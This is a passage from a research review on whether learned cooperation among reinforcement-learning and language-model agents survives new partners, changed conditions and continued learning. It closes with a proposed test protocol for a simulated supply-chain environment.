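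The false reports are also a poor model of deception. A liar usually says what serves its purpose, but these numbers are unrelated to the factory's stock or interests. They carry no more information than silence, and a perfect learner would treat them as silence. Yet in low demand they reduced the total from −52 to −145 without the penalty, and from 8 to −145 with it. This is better evidence that meaningless signals disrupt learning than that lying does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a more strategic liar might do better.

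Language-model agents seem to have benefited more from shared information. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) simulated a supply chain with several stages and found that, without shared information, improving one upstream agent lowered its own costs but raised the cost of the whole chain. This pattern disappeared when agents could share information, and total cost was lowest when they could share information and all had the improvement. The study attributes the original pattern to self-interest, but costs alone cannot establish that, since an agent that sees only its own stage may harm the others without being able to know it. Total cost also would not reveal a transfer like the one from Wang and colleagues' retailer to their factory.

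### When the factory can choose

Wang and colleagues imposed the type of report in three of the four conditions. The results for the factory that always had to tell the truth therefore show what honesty would be worth, but not whether a self-interested agent would learn to be honest. Only the mixed condition tests that, because the factory could choose what kind of report to send. The table shows how often it chose each kind.

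| Setting | True | None | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| High demand, no penalty | 19% | 40% | 41% |
| High demand, penalty | 26% | 39% | 36% |
| Low demand, no penalty | 29% | 31% | 40% |
| Low demand, penalty | 31% | 44% | 25% |

An agent choosing at random would report honestly, report falsely and stay silent about a third of the time each, and the factory's choices stayed fairly close to that. In low demand with the penalty, the factory earned 110 points when it was always honest, but when free to choose, it was honest less than a third of the time and earned 34. The penalty reduced false reports in low demand from 40% to 25%, but the factory mostly replaced them with silence.

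Wang and colleagues compare this behaviour to the "madman strategy", in which a negotiator acts irrationally to confuse an opponent, but there is a simpler explanation. The retailer sees only a number, with no sign of whether it is true, random or a zero that stands for silence. While the factory mixes its reports, the retailer has little reason to rely on any of them, so a single honest report gains the factory almost nothing. Honesty benefits the factory only after the retailer has learned to use the reports, which it can do only if most of them are honest.

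Agent 1 in Supply Chain faces the same obstacle when it first repairs centre 2, but agent 2 has its own reason to start helping. The retailer has no such reason to start trusting random numbers. Experimenters could create one by forcing the factory to report honestly until the retailer relied on its reports, then letting the factory choose while both agents kept learning. If the factory stayed honest, the original difficulty was in getting started. If it went back to mixing its reports, honesty was unstable even between agents that had already learned to benefit from it.

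## Whether trained agents keep cooperating after a change

Bakker and colleagues never put a group that had already learned to share repairs into a world it had not trained in. Such a group can face three kinds of change:

- **New partner:** another agent takes over one of the centres, and every policy stays frozen.
- **New conditions:** the policies stay frozen, but centres break more often, for example, or stand further apart.
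- **Continued learning:** something changes while the agents are still adjusting their policies.

A frozen agent can still react to events, but only in ways that it learned before.

Bakker and colleagues tested only one kind of change, a new partner, and only once, in the selfish-partner test. The selfish agent was not only unhelpful but also unfamiliar to agent 4, because it had learned in a separate training run, in a world with self-repair. Agent 4 may have stopped helping partly because its new partner moved in unfamiliar ways. Replacing agent 3 with a helpful agent from another run would have shown how much this mattered.

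### Strangers who have learned the same game

The best evidence on how trained agents behave with strangers comes from programs that set prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of simple Q-learners as sellers in a simulated market. Each program repeatedly chose one of 15 prices and learned only from its own profit. The two sellers earn the most together when both keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. High prices are a form of cooperation between the sellers, at their customers' expense.

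The pairs averaged 0.67 on a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for a monopolist's price. The researchers then stopped the programs from learning and matched them with partners from other training runs. The average fell to 0.13, although all the programs had learned the same game under the same rules. In an earlier experiment by Calvano and colleagues, rematched programs kept learning. Their profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the possible gain over competition, then partly recovered after tens of thousands more rounds.

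*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) attributes such breakdowns to overfitting, since each program had adapted to one rival. Supply Chain agents should be less prone to this because each trained with seven others. But all eight learned together, so they may share conventions that an agent from another run doesn't know. In the network that splits and rejoins, agent 1 exchanged repairs with agent 2 in some runs and with agent 3 in others. An agent moved from one kind of run to the other might keep visiting the wrong centre, even if all the agents were willing to help.

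Training with several partners may also make cooperation harder to learn. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) randomly assigned pricing agents either to keep one partner or to change partners after every episode. Keeping the same partner raised profits by 0.27 of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). Profits were higher with a fixed partner in all twenty paired comparisons. In Supply Chain, changing partners through random assignment instead helped agents learn to care, but it also changed their positions.

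Some cooperation depends less on familiar partners. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) found that ordinary independent learners performed about as well with new teammates as learners that had trained with a changing set of teammates. However, teammates share the same goal, so a new one may coordinate poorly but gains nothing by exploiting the others.

The pricing programs also show that a reaction can easily be mistaken for punishment. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one program to cut its price for a round, its partner usually cut too, and both later returned to their old prices. The partner also cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs when the program was forced to raise its price, which benefits the partner, so these cuts are not good evidence of retaliation. The reaction also did not make cheating unprofitable. The best possible deviation against a frozen partner raised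 profits by 17.5% on average, so high prices lasted only because neither program had tried it. A frozen Supply Chain group could look stable for the same reason. Training a newcomer to earn as much as possible among three frozen helpers would test this.

### New conditions for frozen agents

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), is the largest test of frozen policies under disturbance. Its 82,620 experiments evaluated 3,060 trained models in 27 settings each. The models covered 18 tasks in four simulated environments (robot hands, drones, traffic signals and voltage control), with 34 variants of the training settings and five random starts for each variant.

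The study distinguishes robustness from resilience. Robustness is how much reward a group earns while a disturbance lasts, and resilience is how much it earns afterwards, starting from the state the disturbance left it in. A supply chain could have one without the other. For example, a group might keep units moving while centres break unusually often, yet never restart once all four centres are down.

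The researchers disturbed what agents observed, which actions they took, or physical properties of the environment such as mass. They applied the first two kinds either weakly to all agents or strongly to one. Three findings bear on Supply Chain:

- Groups that performed better in normal conditions also coped better with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew.
- Coping with disturbed observations was a poor guide to coping with disturbed actions or a changed environment. Coping with a weak disturbance to everyone was likewise a poor guide to coping with a strong disturbance to one agent.
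- Robustness and resilience continued to change during training after normal performance had levelled off.

The third finding matters because Bakker and colleagues compared their groups after training had settled. Two versions of a group saved at different times could earn the same reward but react differently to a disturbance.

All agents in a task shared one reward, so the results transfer only partly to Supply Chain. A disturbance could spoil the agents' coordination, but no agent could gain at the others' expense. In Supply Chain, a disturbance could also remove an agent's reason to help. The warning against relying on a single kind of test therefore still applies, but the sizes of the performance drops do not.

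An apple-harvesting game is closer in its incentives. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, trained four agents that each earned a point per apple. Apples grew back faster when more remained, so an agent that took too many gained points itself but slowed regrowth for all four. In the test, the experimenters removed apples at step 300 of 2,000. The agents then ate the last apple in 25 of 50 episodes. Agents whose reward also included a term for the state of the shared resource did so in 6 of 50.

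Self-interested agents were therefore fragile in these conditions, but the disturbance may not have been the cause, because all 50 episodes included it and some of the 25 groups might have run out of apples anyway. Leaving apples on a tree also differs from walking to a neighbour's centre, because an agent gains immediately by taking too many apples, whereas agent 4, while its own centre works, gains nothing by leaving centre 3 broken.

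### When rewards change during learning

In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that reward one another for cooperating and that keep learning while the size of all rewards changes. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. If only one agent defects, it gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

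In MATE, an existing method, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. For cooperating to score at least as well as defecting whatever the partner does, a token in this game must be worth at least 1 point, because a lone cooperator scores 1 point less than each agent does when both defect. If all rewards double, the token must be worth at least 2 points, so a token fixed at 1 is too small even though the dilemma is the same.

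In the new method, DRIVE, an agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and the reported one, and both adjust their rewards by that difference. When one agent defects repeatedly, the adjustment swaps the two payoffs, so the defector gets −3 and the cooperator gets 0. DRIVE calculates the adjustment from the rewards instead of using a fixed token, so doubling every reward doubles the adjustment too.

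Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times for 4,000 rounds of training in four games with up to twelve agents. They made rewards grow steadily, shrink towards zero, rise in steps or fluctuate. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating under the first three changes and recovered from brief dips in cooperation under the fourth. Agents using MATE lost much of their cooperation in all but one combination of game and change, and sometimes did worse than learners that exchanged nothing.

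MATE's weakness cannot affect Supply Chain agents, because they don't give one another rewards. Doubling the value of every processed unit would double both what an agent loses by making a repair trip and what it gains from a repair in return, so exchanging repairs would be as worthwhile as before. Shrinking all rewards might still disrupt learning, because Bakker and colleagues' training method includes a small fixed bonus for varied behaviour, which would count for more as rewards shrank.

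Changes are most likely to threaten care when they alter what an agent gives up relative to the benefit, as self-repair and distance do. Altmann and colleagues deliberately kept the structure of each dilemma intact, so their results do not cover such changes. DRIVE also depends on truthful reports, so an agent could spoil the adjustment by sending a false reply.

### Noise from a partner that is still learning

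Learning can disturb cooperation even if nothing else changes. A learning agent tries different actions, and its partner can't tell an experiment from a refusal. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, analysed this in the Stag Hunt, where two players can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. In their version, two stag hunters get 5 points each, a hare hunter always gets 2, and a lone stag hunter gets −5. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag is the better choice when

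5q − 5(1 − q) > 2

so q must exceed 0.70. Suppose both players usually hunt stag, but experiments push one of them below 70%. The other then earns more from hares and learns to hunt them, which gives the first player less reason to return to stags. In the paper's model, an ordinary learner that falls below the threshold never recovers.

A risk-averse agent, which prefers less variable rewards, avoids the stag even more. At the paper's standard level of risk aversion, the threshold rises from 0.70 to about 0.75. Instead of risk aversion, Ganguly and colleagues propose making smaller policy updates after stag hunts when the partner is unpredictable.

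The paper's experiments only partly support its theory. The partner behaved randomly and did not learn, so the two-way slide could not occur. Ordinary learners settled on hunting stag about 63% of the time in one experiment, but stayed above 90% in another with 40% partner noise. If 40% noise means the partner chose at random in 40% of rounds, it still hunted stag 80% of the time, so the theory would predict the second result. The paper also uses the same setting to mean caution in one place and optimism in another, which makes the test of its remedy hard to interpret.

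In Supply Chain, by the earlier estimates, agent 1 loses about 0.35 points on a ten-step trip to centre 2, and a repair in return is worth about 2.7 points after discounting. Helping is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of that repair by more than about 13 percentage points (0.35/2.7). For a twenty-step trip, this threshold rises to about 41 percentage points. Noise from learning should therefore do little harm when centres are close together and much more when they are far apart.

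The slower of the two published training runs is consistent with the first half of this prediction. Mutual care had appeared by 350 million steps, and Bakker and colleagues mention no collapse in the rest of the run, which continued to a billion steps.

### Four language models in a supply chain

In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) put language-model agents in charge of a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier, arranged in a line. In each of twelve periods, the supplier decided how much to produce, and each of the other companies ordered goods from the next one in the line. Every company could also post a short public message. Customers wanted about twelve units per period, and goods usually arrived three periods after a company ordered them.

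Such chains are prone to the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand cause larger and larger changes in orders further up the chain. If customers buy 15 units instead of 12, the retailer may order 18 to refill its shelves and hold a little extra. The distributor may then order 24 from the factory. When demand returns to normal, all of them have too much stock and stop ordering. Amar measured the effect as the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

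Three small models each played six games. In three of those games, a fire destroyed the supplier's stock in period 5 and stopped production until the end of period 7. The models' average ratios ranged from 7 to 25 at the retailer and from 13 to 179 at the supplier. A textbook ordering rule produced ratios of about 6 to 7 at the retailer and 41 to 120 at the supplier. Much of the models' excess came from ordering nothing for several periods and then ordering a large batch, although the game had no fixed cost per order that would justify this.

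The agents shared information openly. Between 170 and 207 of each model's 288 messages gave details such as orders, stock or forecasts, and keyword searches found no proposals for secret payments. But the agents gave up nothing by sharing, so this is little evidence of whether they would make sacrifices for one another. Every game had a message board, so there was no comparison for testing whether sharing reduced the bullwhip effect. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, which ran each set-up 32 times, all four kinds of team had lower order variance with shared information.

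Amar then repeated some games with the same customer demand, prompts and settings. The table shows the ratios for one model, GPT-6 Luna, in the games with a fire.

| Demand sequence | Factory, first run | Factory, second run | Supplier, first run | Supplier, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6 | 132.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 113.4 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 83.1 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

The supplier's ratio changed 17-fold in one case. The seed fixed only customer demand, so the models' choices still varied at random, and the chain magnified early differences. Judging by the second set of games alone, the fire made the factory's orders about six times as variable. It made almost no difference in the first set, but technical failures had affected that set's games without a fire. When a model failed to answer, the program recorded an order of zero, as if the agent had chosen it.

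The agents in MANGO Arena followed written instructions and did not train in the chain. At each decision they saw a table of the last six periods, but their networks did not change, so MANGO Arena can't show whether learned cooperation survives a fire. In Supply Chain, as in MANGO Arena, it is hard to draw conclusions from a few runs because the system magnifies chance events.

### How many runs a claim of persistence needs

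Suppose researchers change the conditions for n separately trained groups, and all of them keep cooperating. If each group has probability p of ceasing to cooperate, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the result.

| Groups tested, all still cooperating | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
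| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Bakker and colleagues' experiments used eight runs. Even if all eight succeeded, nearly one in three trained groups could still fail. Extra episodes with the same group show how consistently that group behaves, but not how often training produces such a group. The 50 apple-harvesting episodes have the same limitation. Twenty groups would be a sensible minimum for Supply Chain, and claiming that fewer than 5% of groups fail would require at least 59 groups with no failures.

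### A test protocol for Supply Chain

The experimenters should first train 20 populations of eight agents with the original settings and self-repair off. A straight chain with neighbouring centres 4 tiles apart would make distances easy to change. They should save each population at the end of training and at two earlier points, both after rewards have levelled off. They also need a few populations trained with self-repair on, to supply selfish partners.

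The partner tests can follow *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent tests that places trained agents in a familiar environment with an unfamiliar background population. The tests of new conditions should instead keep the partners the same. Each test below changes one thing at step 300 of an episode, except the partner tests, which change partners at the start.

| Test | Change | Comparison |
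|---|---|---|
| Familiar replacement | Another agent from the same population takes centre 3 | Original group |
| Helpful stranger | A helpful agent from another population takes centre 3 | Familiar replacement |
| Selfish stranger | An agent trained with self-repair takes centre 3 | Helpful stranger |
| More breakdowns | The chance of breaking rises from 25% to 40% per unit | Same group at 25% |
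| Temporary self-repair | Centres mend themselves in ten steps on average until step 600 | Same group without self-repair |
| Longer trips | Gaps between centres are 8 tiles from step 300 | Same group at 4 tiles |

The partner tests should be repeated at the other centres, since agent 1 and agent 4 have different reasons to help. The results for longer trips should be interpreted with particular care because lengthening the trips changes the image that agents see. If agents can no longer find their own centres, the test measures perception rather than willingness to help. More frequent breakdowns and self-repair avoid this problem because they don't change the layout.

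The experimenters should keep everything else fixed, including the other policies, the agents' positions and the arrival times of units. They should also decide in advance which units will break each centre (the third and the seventh, say), so that breakdowns don't differ by chance between the two versions of an episode. Arslan and colleagues used a similar design, copying the game at one moment and continuing it with and without a forced price cut.

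They also subtracted the price cut that a seller would have made just to maximise its immediate profit. This accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment in cases where the rival could see the cut. The equivalent in Supply Chain is to calculate when an agent following the own-centre rule would have helped, and to count only departures from that as a response to the partner.

The main measure should be how long a broken centre waits for a helper while its owner stands on the processing tile. With self-repair on, if a centre mends itself before a helper arrives, the analysis must treat the wait as cut short, not as a quick response. The experimenters should set a threshold before the tests, for example that cooperation persists if the average wait no more than doubles, and report how many of the 20 populations meet it.

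For every episode, they should also record the care matrix as raw counts, the breakages at each centre, each agent's reward, visits to broken centres that did not lead to a repair, and whether the helper's own centre was working when the helper set out. Care reciprocity (S), care direction (D) and the group reward can be calculated from these records.

Researchers could measure recovery with the method in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024). It divides performance after a disturbance by performance in an undisturbed episode, first over the period of decline and then over the period of recovery. Researchers should report the two ratios separately, because the paper's combined score also includes the time before the disturbance. If output halves for 200 steps, the combined score is 0.75 when the disturbance starts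 at step 200 and 0.90 when it starts at step 800.

The final tests let the agents learn again. One copy of each population should continue training with a change, such as self-repair, in place throughout, and another without it. Both should train for at least 400 million steps, since mutual care took up to 350 million to appear in the original runs. The experimenters should then undo the change and measure how long the agents take to resume helping. If they resume within a few million steps, they had kept most of what they learned, but if they take as long as they did the first time, the change had erased it.
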